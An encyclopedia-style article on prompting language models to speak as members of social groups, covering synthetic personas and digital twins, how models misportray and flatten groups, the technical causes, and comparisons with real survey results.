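# AI Simulation of Social Groups: Misrepresentation and the Displacement of Real Participation

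## How AI systems are made to speak as members of social groups

AI simulation of social groups means instructing an AI system to answer questions, join a discussion or speak in public as though it belonged to a group, such as women, blind people, Republican voters or a bank's customers. The system is nearly always a large language model, the type of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Academics, polling firms, consumer companies and political campaigns have tried it, largely because a model answers in seconds and costs far less than a person. Critics object that the simulated voice may misrepresent the group, and that it may replace the people it imitates, who then lose their say and their control over how others see them.

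The basic way to make a language model speak as a member of a social group is to give it a one-sentence instruction, called an identity prompt. A model working under such a prompt is called a synthetic persona. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, instructed four models to "Speak from the perspective of" a named group "living in America". In one run, GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, was given the identity of a person with impaired vision and a question about immigration. It produced an answer about being unable to see the crowds at the border or the faces of the people seeking entry, with views "rooted more in the sounds, words, and feelings described to me".

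In mid-2023, Wang and colleagues prompted models to answer as a blind American on legal status, border security and family-based migration. A blind American presumably has opinions on these issues for much the same reasons as anyone else, but blindness was the only fact the prompt gave about the speaker, and the answer based the whole opinion on it. Today's models are far stronger, but people still build personas in much the same way. The obvious remedy has been to put more facts into the prompt.

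### From a label to a digital twin

The least detailed way to make a model speak as a member of a group is to give it a demographic label, which can be one trait, as in the example above, or a list of them. *Your Polls on ChatGPT* (Morris, 2025) describes a popular version in survey work, in which researchers give a model a list of a real person's demographic and political traits and have it answer in that person's place, as a synthetic respondent. A typical list has a dozen or so items, such as age, sex, region, religion, income and party. Repeating this with a thousand lists that match the make-up of a country produces a synthetic sample, which pollsters also call a silicon sample.

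A written life story adds details that a label lacks. It can be very short. Wang and colleagues tried life stories of at least five sentences each, written by online workers. One described a speaker who had a cat named George and liked chicken and rice. A user can also ask the chatbot to invent the character it will then play, which *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026) calls the flimsiest option. Claudio Novelli, a researcher at Yale's Digital Ethics Lab whom Karpas interviewed, complains that such personas reproduce average behaviour well but outliers badly, and in politics the outliers often influence everyone else. Novelli prefers synthetic populations, which match the distribution of certain traits across a public without copying any individual.

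The most detailed kind of persona is the digital twin, which draws on extensive data about one real person. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested twins of American participants who had answered 500 questions over four rounds, taking 145 minutes on average. Of these questions, 14 were demographic, 279 came from personality tests, and 85 measured cognitive abilities. The rest covered economic preferences, classic experiments on biased judgement, and prices. The researchers put each person's answers, about 128,000 characters of text, into the prompt of the model GPT-4.1, then gave the person and the twin the same new questions. They also built one version of each twin from a summary a tenth as long and another from the 14 demographic items alone. Full twins were better than the demographic versions at telling one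 participant from another, but hardly better at predicting a given participant's actual answer.

Unlike a label or an invented story, a twin is based on a particular living person, who could in principle read its answers and object.

### Who uses them, and for what

Social scientists were early to use models in place of people. *The Problems of LLM-generated Data in Social Science Research* (Rossi, Harrison and Shklovski, 2024) describes researchers who fill a simulated social media platform with personas to find out which design produces the most toxic talk, and others who run classic experiments on models. In one such experiment, the economist John Horton gave a model a 1988 problem about dividing a budget between highway safety and car safety, and the output showed the same bias towards the status quo as the human subjects had. More recent projects simulate public opinion directly. For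 *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) had 18 models role-play Americans' views on policy and compared the output with a large election survey. In November, Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026) examined in *Polling Without People* whether personas can mimic respondents in pre-election polls, using the US midterms as the test.

Commercial pollsters have also begun to simulate respondents, some more cautiously than others. Marlar and Ritter, in *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*, report that about 1,000 members of Gallup's panel gave in-depth interviews from autumn 2025, and that Gallup and the start-up Simile made an AI agent from each person's answers. Gallup wants to know whether such agents can pre-test survey questions, try out new ideas cheaply and model the responses of hard-to-reach groups, but it has ruled out using them for its published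 population estimates. YouGov already sells a product, Parallax, that matches digital twins one-to-one with members of its panel and lets clients check the simulated answers with a quick survey of real people. Ipsos is building panels of digital twins with a laboratory at Stanford. Verasight, which sells surveys of humans and so has a stake in the answer, mentions further launches over the past year in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*

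At the Pew Research Center, "Real people, not machines, answer our surveys," wrote Deane (2026) in *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work*. Two days later, Pew published its own test of digital twins. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reported that the twins did a poor job of estimating the public mood.

Much of the money is in product research. Simile has raised $100 million and names the pharmacy chain CVS Health, the drinks maker Suntory and the Brazilian bank Itaú among its customers. Most of its services are mundane, such as testing a design on simulated shoppers before an expensive launch. It also advertises access to "niche populations" and to groups that are hard to engage. If a company gets a wrong answer about the tastes of a small market segment, the mistake mostly hurts the company. Simulating a hard-to-engage group is more worrying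 when the group is a minority whose views a public body ought to hear.

Political campaigns have begun to consider synthetic focus groups, in which AI personas react to a slogan or a policy. Novelli's team wrote rules for when a party may use one. Under these rules, a party that wants to understand how voters make sense of politics should talk to voters, because a simulation misses the silences and embarrassment that make focus groups valuable. If the party is choosing between options, whether it may use a simulation depends on the stakes and on how closely the personas match real people. It may use one for internal brainstorming, but not to decide whether to join an alliance. Greenwood (2026) takes a similar view in *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters*, published in a trade magazine for campaign professionals, accepting that synthetic respondents may yield some useful predictions but insisting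 that they differ fundamentally from human beings.

Simulated voices have also been used in policy discussions. In one trial, an AI voice filled an "empty chair" at a citizens' assembly, a body of ordinary people who study an issue and make recommendations.

### The reasons people give

*The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) gives the most systematic account of the motives for replacing human participants with generative AI. It examines sixteen proposals (thirteen papers and technical reports, three commercial products) and records every reason given in each. Ten favoured replacement, five were mixed and one was critical.

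| Motive | Proposals that give it, out of 16 | An example from the proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Speed and scale | 14 | A model labels data without pause or fatigue |
| Lower cost | 8 | One estimate puts a model at about a thirtieth of the price of online workers |
| More diverse data | 8 | A researcher can simulate gender and racial diversity with a prompt |
| Protection from harm | 6 | Nobody has to take part in an experiment on what to say to a suicidal person |

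Agnew and colleagues started from proposals that had attracted attention and followed the citations outward, so their counts show what prominent advocates argued around 2023, not how often each motive drives a project today. Speed and lower cost benefit whoever runs the study, while diversity and protection are supposed to benefit the people being studied. These last two motives apply particularly to people whom researchers find hard to recruit or whom the questions might hurt. Minorities therefore become early candidates for simulation, with their own inclusion as the justification.

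Wang and colleagues reviewed 15 papers and found four reasons for giving a model an identity, as distinct from reasons for using a model at all.

- The answer may depend on the identity altogether. "What is it like to be a woman in American society today?" is a question that only women can answer from experience.
- The identity may be relevant without being decisive, as in a poll about immigration or a survey on workplace harassment.
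- The task may call for a subjective judgement that varies with background, such as whether a social media message is offensive.
- The user may simply want wider coverage, meaning a larger range of different reactions to, say, a new app.

Wang and colleagues rightly distinguish between different uses of AI in place of members of a social group. When an answer depends entirely on a person's identity, the evidence is that person's own testimony, which an AI cannot give. The researchers find replacement easier to defend in some labelling tasks, where their measurements showed little distortion, and easier still when a designer only wants a range of reactions and does not claim that any of them came from a real community.

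### Two ways to go wrong

Three terms describe ways a simulated persona can misrepresent a group. *Misportrayal* occurs when a persona's answers resemble what outsiders say about a group more than what its members say about themselves. Wang and colleagues give the example of the immigration answer that kept returning to eyesight. *Flattening* is the loss of differences of opinion and experience within a group. When the same researchers asked what it is like to be non-binary, the models often generated the same complaint about people ignoring one's pronouns, whereas a human participant described using both "he" and "they" and called the matter complicated. *Essentialising* means treating an identity as if it fixed how a person thinks or talks. For example, GPT-4 produced "Hey girl!" as a greeting from a Black woman and "Hey, friend!" as one from a white man.

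These errors can occur together. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that synthetic respondents in Pew's test made some answers look nearly universal and also exaggerated the differences between demographic groups. A reader of such a survey would think that groups disagree more than they do.

Three other terms describe how simulated answers are used in relation to human participation and how they can affect it. *Substitution* is the use of simulated answers instead of human participants, as when a research team turns the materials of an old user study into prompts and analyses the output as if participants had written it. A *supplement* is the use of simulated answers alongside human ones, as when a YouGov client explores fifty questions with twins and then asks live panel members the five that matter. *Crowding out* is a fall in real participation,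 or in its influence, that simulated voices cause, as would happen if a transport authority added a "disabled passenger" persona to its consultations, found it convenient, and after a year stopped inviting disabled passengers.

That authority began with a supplement, and displacement came later through habit and budget, without any decision to substitute. So a promise to supplement, which Gallup and YouGov both make in some form, can't by itself guarantee the outcome. AI can also crowd out real participation indirectly. Jennifer Stromer-Galley, a professor at Syracuse University who studies campaigns, told Karpas of a worry that political leaders will learn from AI what the public thinks and then reflect it back to the public. Real voters' views would then count for less, even if nobody had cancelled a meeting or a survey.

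Any simulation of a group raises the questions of whether it depicts the group correctly and whether it displaces the group's members.

Making simulations more accurate would not settle whether they should replace real participation. If a model could forecast without error how each resident of a village would vote on a proposed dam, the villagers would still not have decided anything. Agnew and colleagues distinguish practical obstacles that better models may remove from conflicts that no improvement in the model would resolve. The obstacles are that models produce made-up facts, reflect public attitudes from the time of their training, and capture minority opinion poorly, and that text has no reaction times or facial expressions. The main conflict is that a participant can refuse, withdraw or complain, and a stand-in cannot do so on the participant's behalf. Wang and colleagues, whose main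 evidence is about distortion, also hold that a technical fix would not settle the question of whom a researcher excludes and why.

A simulation can also misrepresent a group without displacing its members. For example, a survey designer might use a crude persona to catch confusing wording. The persona may be a caricature of the group, but it displaces nobody as long as real members answer the finished survey.

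An organisation has a reason to keep talking to people when a simulation of them is obviously bad, but that reason weakens as the simulation improves. Gallup, for instance, makes demonstrated accuracy a condition for any wider use of its agents. This is sensible as a standard of measurement, but it also means that every gain in accuracy opens more settings in which someone could leave the real group out.

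## Why language models distort the groups they imitate

How accurate a simulated group can become depends on where its errors come from. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a large body of text, then train it further to give answers that people like. Errors about social groups can enter at either stage, or later through the prompt and settings someone chooses. Better training could remove some of these errors, but a stronger model would still reproduce the ones that come from how people build personas.

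### Text about a group and text by its members

Training text seldom records who wrote it. A blind woman who complains online about her landlord has no reason to mention that she is blind, so nothing in the post connects her opinion with blindness. The word "blind" appears mostly in text about blindness, and the writer may well be a sighted journalist, a relative or a charity. According to Wang and colleagues, models misportray groups because an identity label leads them to imitate text that mentions the identity, which outsiders are at least as likely as members to have written.

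An invented example shows how far this can go. Suppose 70% of a group's members hold view A, but outsiders who imitate the group express view A only 30% of the time. Members wrote 20% of the text that names the group, and outsiders wrote the other 80%. A model that reproduces this text perfectly will express view A with probability

$$0.2 \times 0.7 + 0.8 \times 0.3 = 0.38$$

So a view held by a large majority comes out as a minority view, even though the model has matched its training text exactly. Training on ten times as much text in the same mix would still produce 38%. Most personas would express view A only if members wrote more than half of the text. Alternatively, a record of who wrote what would let the model learn the members' 70% separately.

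Wang and colleagues expect the problem to be worst for groups that outsiders mention more often than members do. White Americans, for instance, rarely mention their own whiteness because they treat it as the norm, and outsiders often discuss non-binary people and blind people. If this explanation is right, prompting a model with a name should work better than prompting it with an identity label, because people's names appear next to what they write. Replacing "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre usually moved the answers closer to those of Black participants, though not all the way.

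Models also make the reverse association, from a description to an identity. In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) asked five models to invent the person behind each of 826 simulated sets of answers to a personality questionnaire. They then changed the answers to give the highest possible score for psychoticism, a trait psychologists associate with aggression and antisocial behaviour. The share of non-binary people among GPT-4o's personas rose from 29% to 89%, and the share of LGBTQ+ people from 30% to 94%. Amidei and colleagues know of no research that links psychoticism to either identity. Given the same altered answers, Llama 3.1 70B produced 94% men and GPT-3.5's mix of genders hardly changed, so the link seems to come from how developers trained particular models.

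### Does the training loss flatten groups?

Flattening needs a different explanation. Wang and colleagues blame cross-entropy, the loss (error score) that developers minimise in training. They argue that it favours the likelier output and so discourages a wide range of answers. I.e. if most women say one thing, the model learns to say only that. But this gets the loss wrong. Where *p* is the true share of each view and *q* is the probability that the model gives it, cross-entropy is

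$$H(p,q) = -\sum_i p_i \log q_i$$

If a group's views split 60/30/10, a model that predicts exactly that split has a loss of 0.90, using natural logarithms. A model that gives the most popular view 98% and the others 1% each has a loss of 1.85, about twice as high. The loss is lowest when the model's distribution *q* equals the group's distribution *p*, and it is infinite if the model assigns zero probability to a view that some members hold.

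*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) turns this into a theorem about diversity. It measures how often two independent answers to the same prompt match, which for a 60/30/10 split is 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46. The model's rate can differ from the population's by at most the square root of the model's excess loss, which is how far its cross-entropy is above the minimum. So a model close to the minimum for a given population can't spread its answers much more evenly than that population does.

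They also tested this by fine-tuning four small models (training them further) on answers to three large surveys. Before fine-tuning, three of the four repeated themselves a median of 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as real respondents. After fine-tuning on enough survey answers, all four came close to the human level. This is good evidence that flattening isn't built into the training loss, but weaker evidence that a fine-tuned model represents a group accurately, because the measure doesn't depend on which view is most popular. A model that reversed the split to 10/30/60 would also score 0.46.

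Scarce text is one reason language models flatten groups. The training loss is an average over the whole corpus, so if a community appears in one passage out of 100,000, a model can get its opinions badly wrong with almost no effect on the loss. Small samples also tend to look more unanimous than the populations they come from, since a single testimony from a village contains a single opinion. Skobelev and colleagues show that this kind of random error always pushes a model towards repetition. However, biases from earlier training can push the other way and outweigh it, so scarcity alone doesn't guarantee flattening.

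Missing author labels also contribute to flattening, though less directly. In the invented example above, mixing members' text with outsiders' text produced a 38/62 split, which is more even than the real 70/30. The mixture is less varied than the group only if outsiders mostly express the same view. If they expressed view A just 5% of the time, the model would learn an 18% rate for that view, and 82% of its personas would give the stock answer. Without labels, the model also has trouble learning how the views of Black women and white women differ, for example, because most of what either group writes mentions neither race nor gender.

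### Preference training and sampling

After the first stage of training, developers usually show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train the model towards the preferred ones. A penalty stops it from drifting too far from the original model. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, worked out where this procedure ends up if the raters disagree. When a share *p* of raters prefers answer *y*, the ideal result of training is

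$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, p^{1/\beta}$$

Here π_ref is the original model's probability and β is the strength of the penalty. Developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the raters' preference odds to a power between 10 and 100. Suppose the original model finds two answers equally likely and 80% of raters prefer the first, which is odds of 4 to 1. With β at 0.1, the trained model favors the first answer by 4¹⁰ to 1, or about a million to one. A 60/40 split among raters becomes roughly 98/2.

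This is much more likely than cross-entropy to be the main cause of flattening. There are two further reasons to suspect it. According to research that Skobelev and colleagues summarise, raters tend to prefer typical-sounding answers even when the alternatives are equally correct, so the conventional opinion has an advantage before any amplification. Raters also can't restore a view that the original model has almost dropped. In a simplified case from *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024), a model that starts with a 99% to 1% split between two views keeps that split even if raters are evenly divided, and a view that starts at zero stays there.

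But the formula describes an ideal endpoint, which actual training may not reach. Skobelev and colleagues also mention an experiment in which preference training narrowed the range of summaries but made no meaningful difference to diversity when models followed instructions. Wang and colleagues found flat answers even from a model trained without it. Preference training probably explains much, but not all, of the flattening in commercial chatbots.

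The last step is sampling, i.e. picking an answer from the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature, *T*, controls how strongly the choice favours the likeliest option. The program raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

For a model that has learned the 60/30/10 split correctly, the results are:

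| Temperature | First view | Second view | Third view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 47% | 33% | 19% |
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| approaching 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

At a temperature near zero, a thousand identical personas will all give the majority's answer, even if the model's probabilities reflect that 40% of the group disagrees. Researchers often choose a low temperature because it makes results repeatable.

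Raising the temperature corrects the distortion only if somebody knows how much the earlier steps have narrowed the answers. At *T* = 2, a model that was accurate to begin with nearly doubles the smallest view's share of answers. If preference training has raised every probability to the 10th power, undoing it would take a temperature of about 10. That is conceivable for one-word answers, but in longer text the temperature affects every word, and unlikely words accumulate. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4 was already producing nonsense at 1.4. *Seeing Is Not Perceiving* (2026), a test of simulated consumers, found too little variation at every temperature tested, and changing the model or the prompt didn't solve the problem either.

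Another approach is to ask the model for the distribution of answers directly. Models can sometimes describe a distribution but fail to sample from it, a mismatch that *Sample What You Say* (2026) tries to remove through training. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists a remedy that requires no further training, which is to request several plausible answers at once, with a probability for each.

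### Why more personas don't help

A larger random sample makes an ordinary poll more accurate because random differences between respondents average out, but adding personas doesn't remove a bias they all share. In the invented example, 100 personas would put support for view A at 38%, with a standard error of about 5 percentage points. With 10,000 personas, the standard error falls to half a point, which makes the estimate look more certain even though it is still 32 points below the true figure of 70%.

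Real people's answers are noisy, but the noise averages out as more people are asked. Three randomly chosen members of this group would have a typical error of about 26 points, already smaller than the error from any number of personas. The example is extreme, but *Synthetic social data* (2025) found a similar pattern in real data. A single human respondent came closer to the full human average than the synthetic data did in 47.5% of cases, two did so in 60.8%, and 128 in 97.6%.

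Asking the same persona again also recovers little of the variation found among real people. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) had GPT-5-mini answer 15 questions three times as each of 1,000 personas. The answers varied between runs by only 12% as much as real people's answers vary after accounting for their profiles.

### Variation within groups and between them

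The synthetic respondents in Pew's test agreed too much on some questions and also exaggerated the differences between groups. A standard formula shows how a model can do both. Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, splits into two parts. For an answer *Y* and a group *G*,

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{E}\{\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid G)\} + \mathrm{Var}\{\mathrm{E}(Y \mid G)\}$$

The first part is the average variation within groups, and the second is the variation between the groups' averages. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026) gives the example of two equally large groups with real averages of 30% and 70%, which a model simulates as 50% each. The overall average is correct, but the estimate for each group is off by 20 percentage points. The table shows two other ways a simulation can fail.

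| | Group 1 says yes | Group 2 says yes | Overall | Variance within groups | Variance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 30% | 70% | 50% | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Difference erased | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
| Difference exaggerated | 10% | 90% | 50% | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Nearly everyone agrees | 85% | 95% | 90% | 0.0875 | 0.0025 |

The distortion in the third row is the hardest to detect because the overall result and the total variance of 0.25 both match the real ones. Yet disagreement within each group has fallen by more than half, and the gap between the groups has doubled. In the fourth row, variation shrinks both within and between groups.

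Suchecki and Florès measured how much of the variance in survey answers a person's profile explains. They built 14,000 personas, each from the profile of one respondent to the European Social Survey, and compared each persona's answers with that respondent's. On a scale where the total variance of the human answers is 1, the profile explained 0.192 and left 0.808 unexplained. The corresponding figures were 0.617 and 0.255 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 0.468 and 0.147 for GPT-5-mini. The profile therefore explained two to three times as much variance in the models' answers as in the human ones, and the models' answers lacked most of the variation found among people with similar profiles.

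Some of the human remainder is presumably noise, such as careless answers, that a model shouldn't copy. The gap persisted even when Suchecki and Florès assumed that the human answers were only half reliable. However, they tested only two fairly lightweight models with one prompt format.

The researchers' explanation is that a persona gives the typical answer for its profile, inferred from a few cues. The cue closest in meaning to the question tends to have the most influence. When the researchers removed the most important cue, the second most important took its place for 13 of the 15 questions. This may also be why the blind persona kept turning answers about immigration back to eyesight.

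Language models can exaggerate the influence of politics in particular. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, report that Americans' political leaning explains about 1.5% of the real variation in their confidence in banks, but up to about 67% in the simulated answers. Larger models exaggerated at least as much as the smallest one. But models don't always exaggerate group differences. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (2026) found that models understated how much well-being varies between people, but largely preserved how it relates to social and economic position.

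### One persona, one identity

Even a detailed persona stays the same in every situation, unlike a person. Harry and Feng (2026) argue in *Personas Are Not People* that this is a separate cause of distortion. A person may be an employee, a parent and a friend, and the situation determines which of these identities is active. In their example, a city tests a flood warning on simulated residents. A real resident may ignore a text message from the city but leave at once when a neighbour knocks. A persona will reject every version of the warning if its profile includes the line "distrusts authorities" and accept every version if it doesn't.

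Harry and Feng analyzed personality scores from three posts by each of 1,667 Reddit users and found that only about 1% of the variation came from stable differences between people. For personas with a fixed trait, the share was 91%, or 80% when the prompt also mentioned the context. A single Reddit post is a poor guide to personality, so I expect the 1% understates how stable people are, but the gap is still very large.

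Harry and Feng also offer a proof that richer personas and larger models can't solve the problem. The proof concerns the part of a person's reaction to a situation that is unique to that person, beyond what is typical of people in the same state of mind. It assumes that neither the persona's text nor the situation the person happens to be in contains any information about this unique part. The output of a fixed persona depends only on the text, the situation and random noise, so it can't correlate with the unique part, whatever the model.

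The proof's assumptions already contain much of its conclusion. Harry and Feng respond that the result weakens only gradually, since a small leak of information permits only a small correlation. But they accept that the first assumption fails when a persona is built from a person's own behaviour in many situations. The proof is therefore strong for personas based on one-line labels, but much weaker for a digital twin based on a long record of the person it imitates.

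Their own alternative first picks an identity to suit the situation, then has the model act it out. This cut the share of variation that came from differences between people to about 29%, much closer to the real figure. It was no better than fixed personas at capturing what was unique to each person, and every method scored close to zero on that measure.

### Wording, order and date

The order of facts in a prompt can change a language model's estimate of a voter's opinion, even though listing her age before her religion wouldn't change what she thinks. Shor and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the profiles of 200 survey respondents in 100 random orders, keeping the facts and wording the same. Across 30 policy questions, the gap between the highest and lowest estimates of public support ranged from 6 to 20 percentage points. Estimated support for allowing abortion only in cases of rape, incest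 or danger to the mother's life varied between 21% and 41%.

Those are the extremes of 100 runs. The standard deviations were between 1 and 4 points, and some of that variation may be ordinary randomness, which repeated runs in a single order would have revealed. GPT-3.5 is also very old, but it isn't clear that the problem has gone away in newer models. Harry and Feng used the newer Claude Haiku 4.5 to simulate a survey of Black Americans about advertisements for a clinical trial, and checked whether the personas reproduced the direction of six published effects. Fixed personas got five right, but they got none right after the researchers added one neutral sentence about the advertisement's theme. Guessing would get three right on average, so the first score was probably luck.

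Suchecki and Florès acknowledge that prompt order may also have affected their results. They always listed personal values last, just before the question, and values accounted for more than half of the predictable variation in the models' answers.

Finally, a model's picture of a group dates from its training, a limit Amidei and colleagues call "value lock-in". The training data of Claude Haiku 4.5 end in February 2025, so a study that used it in November 2026 relied on opinions at least 21 months old. A user can paste recent news into the prompt, but the model's prediction of the group's reaction still depends on what people wrote before. This matters little for attitudes that change slowly, but a lot when a recent event has shifted a group's views, which is often when people want to poll it.

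Testing a model on old surveys can also make it look more accurate than it is. If the answers were in its training text, the model may just be reproducing them, and its score is then weak evidence of how well it would predict answers to a new question.

### What better training could fix

The narrowing caused by preference training looks the easiest to fix. Slocum and colleagues split the usual penalty into two parts, one of which controls variety separately. At one setting, a model trained on raters who split 80/20 between two answers should give those answers in the same ratio, provided the original model was equally likely to give either. But quality fell at that setting in practice, and a compromise worked best.

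Training on text or survey answers that come with reliable information about who wrote them would address the cause of misportrayal. Wang and colleagues explicitly exclude such training from their criticism. The fine-tuning results suggest that it would also help with flattening. More frequent retraining would keep opinions more up to date, but only if it included recent text from the group. Using a larger model with the same training text would not add the information needed to distinguish members of the group from outsiders.

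Some problems need a different design. Developers can average over many prompt orders and stop asking a model for "diverse personas", which tends to produce a cluster of stereotypes. In *Persona Generators*, Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026) had an AI system repeatedly rewrite the program that creates the personas, keeping the versions whose personas gave the widest range of answers. The resulting populations were more varied than those from ordinary prompting, and they matched real distributions of personality traits better than personas based on US demographic statistics did. But covering the range of possible opinions does not establish how many people hold each one.

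When a prompt gives only a person's identity, no training method stops the model from essentialising them. The only remedy is to change the prompt, for example by describing what the person does or believes.

Where real answers are available, fine-tuning may not be the best use for them. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, found biases of 24% to 86% in estimates from simulated answers alone. Correcting the estimates with human answers brought the bias below 5%. With a fixed number of human answers, using most of them for correction worked better than using most of them for training. Both uses require asking members of the group, which is hardest for the small groups whose text is already scarce.

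## Simulated groups compared with real survey answers

The most direct way to measure how far a model distorts a group is to put the same questions to real and simulated members. Researchers usually start from a finished survey, turn each respondent's profile into a persona, and compare the two sets of percentages. The usual score is the mean absolute error, which is the average gap across a question's *K* answer options:

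$$\mathrm{MAE} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} |\hat{p}_k - p_k|$$

Here *p* is the share of real people who chose an option and *p̂* is the share of personas who chose it. If real people split 40% approve, 55% disapprove and 5% don't know, and the personas split 46%, 53% and 1%, the error is (6 + 2 + 4)/3, or 4 percentage points.

A simulation shouldn't be expected to match a survey exactly, because a second real survey wouldn't either. On an evenly split question, the result from a random sample of 1,000 people differs from the true figure by about 1.3 points on average, and the result for a subgroup of 100 people within that sample differs by about 4. So a 4-point error for a whole country is a real mistake, but the same error for a small subgroup may be sampling error in the human data.

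Subgroup error is calculated the same way, but within one group at a time. It can be large even when the national figure looks accurate, because errors in opposite directions cancel out across groups.

### Questions the model may have seen before

The main weakness of comparing simulated answers with real ones is that the model's training text may have included the real answers. StatSocial, a company that sells digital twins, advertises an average error of 3.3 points in *Digital Twins Validation Benchmark Study 2*. StatSocial places that error between the 1 to 3 points it considers typical of panels recruited at random and the 5 to 6 points it considers typical of panels that anyone can join. The benchmarks it names include Pew, Gallup, the Census Bureau and the Federal Reserve, all of which publish their results widely. StatSocial also uses data on the behaviour of real adults, so its accuracy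 may not come only from memorised answers, but a comparison with published figures can't show how much of the accuracy does.

A researcher can avoid this by asking about something that happened after the training data end, using a survey with unpublished results, or predicting an election. However, the first option also tests whether the model has information about the event. A persona without information about a military strike may misstate public awareness of it even if the model represents the group very well.

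### From algorithmic fidelity to its critics

*Out of One, Many* (2022), by Argyle and colleagues, popularized the idea that a model could stand in for many different groups. They introduced the term *algorithmic fidelity* for how accurately a model reflects the distribution of attitudes in different groups, including combinations such as Black immigrants or female Republicans. They argued that GPT-3 had high algorithmic fidelity. One test used descriptions of thousands of respondents to the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. GPT-3's predictions matched about 90% of their actual votes, according to Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*.

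That was impressive for a model from 2020, but votes are unusually easy to predict. Most Americans who identify with a party vote for it, so a simple rule based on party would also predict most votes correctly. Santurkar and colleagues reported in 2023 that such techniques worked much better for majority groups, especially white Americans, than for others.

In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, Bisbee and colleagues had ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo adopt personas with demographic and political traits and rate its feelings towards social and political groups. The ratings varied far less than those of real respondents. The same prompt also gave different results in April and July 2023, because OpenAI had changed the model in between.

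Newer models seem to have improved more in consistency than in accuracy. Jahn, Klinke and colleagues ran a survey about plant-based meat in three weekly waves, with three human samples and 21 synthetic ones from ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) reports that the synthetic samples became surprisingly good at reproducing their own earlier results, but not as good at reproducing the human ones. A company that checks a synthetic panel by running the same study twice would therefore learn very little about whether the answers are right.

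Jahn and colleagues recruited their human samples through Prolific, which sells researchers access to online participants. Prolific, like Verasight, would lose business if synthetic respondents replaced people, while StatSocial would gain. Several studies in this field come from companies with a stake in the result, so their methods deserve more attention than their headline findings.

### What Verasight found

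Verasight has published a series of comparisons between simulated and real survey answers since 2025. For the first, it surveyed 1,500 American adults and made a persona from each one's demographic and political traits. GPT-4o-mini's estimate of Donald Trump's approval rating was off by about 4 points. Verasight later reported that the errors averaged about 15 points for Black and Hispanic respondents and reached 30 points in some small subgroups. The model also misclassified about a fifth of the people who disapproved of Trump as approving of him.

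One question in this test was about whether to limit local zoning rules so that more homes could be built. It was chosen because the model was unlikely to have seen polls on it. The model got the leading answer wrong, exaggerated support for both sides and produced almost no "don't know" answers. Leaving out those answers misrepresents people who have never thought about zoning as having a position on it.

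The second test added each person's voting history and opinion of Trump's tariffs, switched to GPT-5, and had the model reason step by step. These changes helped most with predicting votes for Congress but made the estimate of Trump's approval worse. According to Verasight, the simulated answers on immigration stayed far off in every version of the test.

The third test, reported in *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* (Morris and Leff, 2026), went beyond politics to everyday topics such as health care, education and technology. GPT-5.2 answered 52 questions on behalf of 2,000 respondents, with an average error of 14.5 points. Morris and Leff left out questions that allowed several answers because the model did so badly on them. The accompanying data page, Verasight's *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, highlights options that more than 5% of humans chose but fewer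 than 1% of the simulated respondents did. This is a clear case of flattening, because these minority experiences are almost or entirely missing from the synthetic survey.

In June 2026, Verasight tried to build the strongest version it could. The system, called THESEUS, worked in several steps:

1. It drew 1,000 people from anonymous census records, keeping each one's age, sex, race, education, income and location.
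2. Statistical models, trained on about 15,000 real Verasight interviews, filled in each person's likely party, ideology, 2024 vote, view of their own finances and news habits.
3. GPT-5.4 received the profile and gave a probability for each possible answer to 16 questions.
4. Weighting adjusted the results to match the population.

These simulated people, which Verasight calls digital twins, have partly invented profiles, and none of them copies the opinions of a particular real person.

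The average error fell to 6.6 points, with a very wide range:

| Question | Average error (points) |
|---|---|
| Which party's candidate for Congress | 1.8 |
| Approval of Trump | 2.1 |
| High-skilled immigration | 4.1 |
| Government health insurance for all | 6.5 |
| Deporting all undocumented immigrants | 9.2 |
| Voting for a third-party candidate | 10.1 |
| Taxes and social spending in the federal budget | 11.0 |
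| Awareness of the US strike on Venezuela | 12.8 |

The first two results are close to what a real poll of 1,000 people would achieve. But simulation adds least on these questions, because pollsters ask them every week, and party, ideology and past vote together account for over 95% of the variation in the answers. It is less fair to criticize simulation for the Venezuela result, because the strike took place after the model's training data ended, and the question was about how much news people had seen, not what they thought of it.

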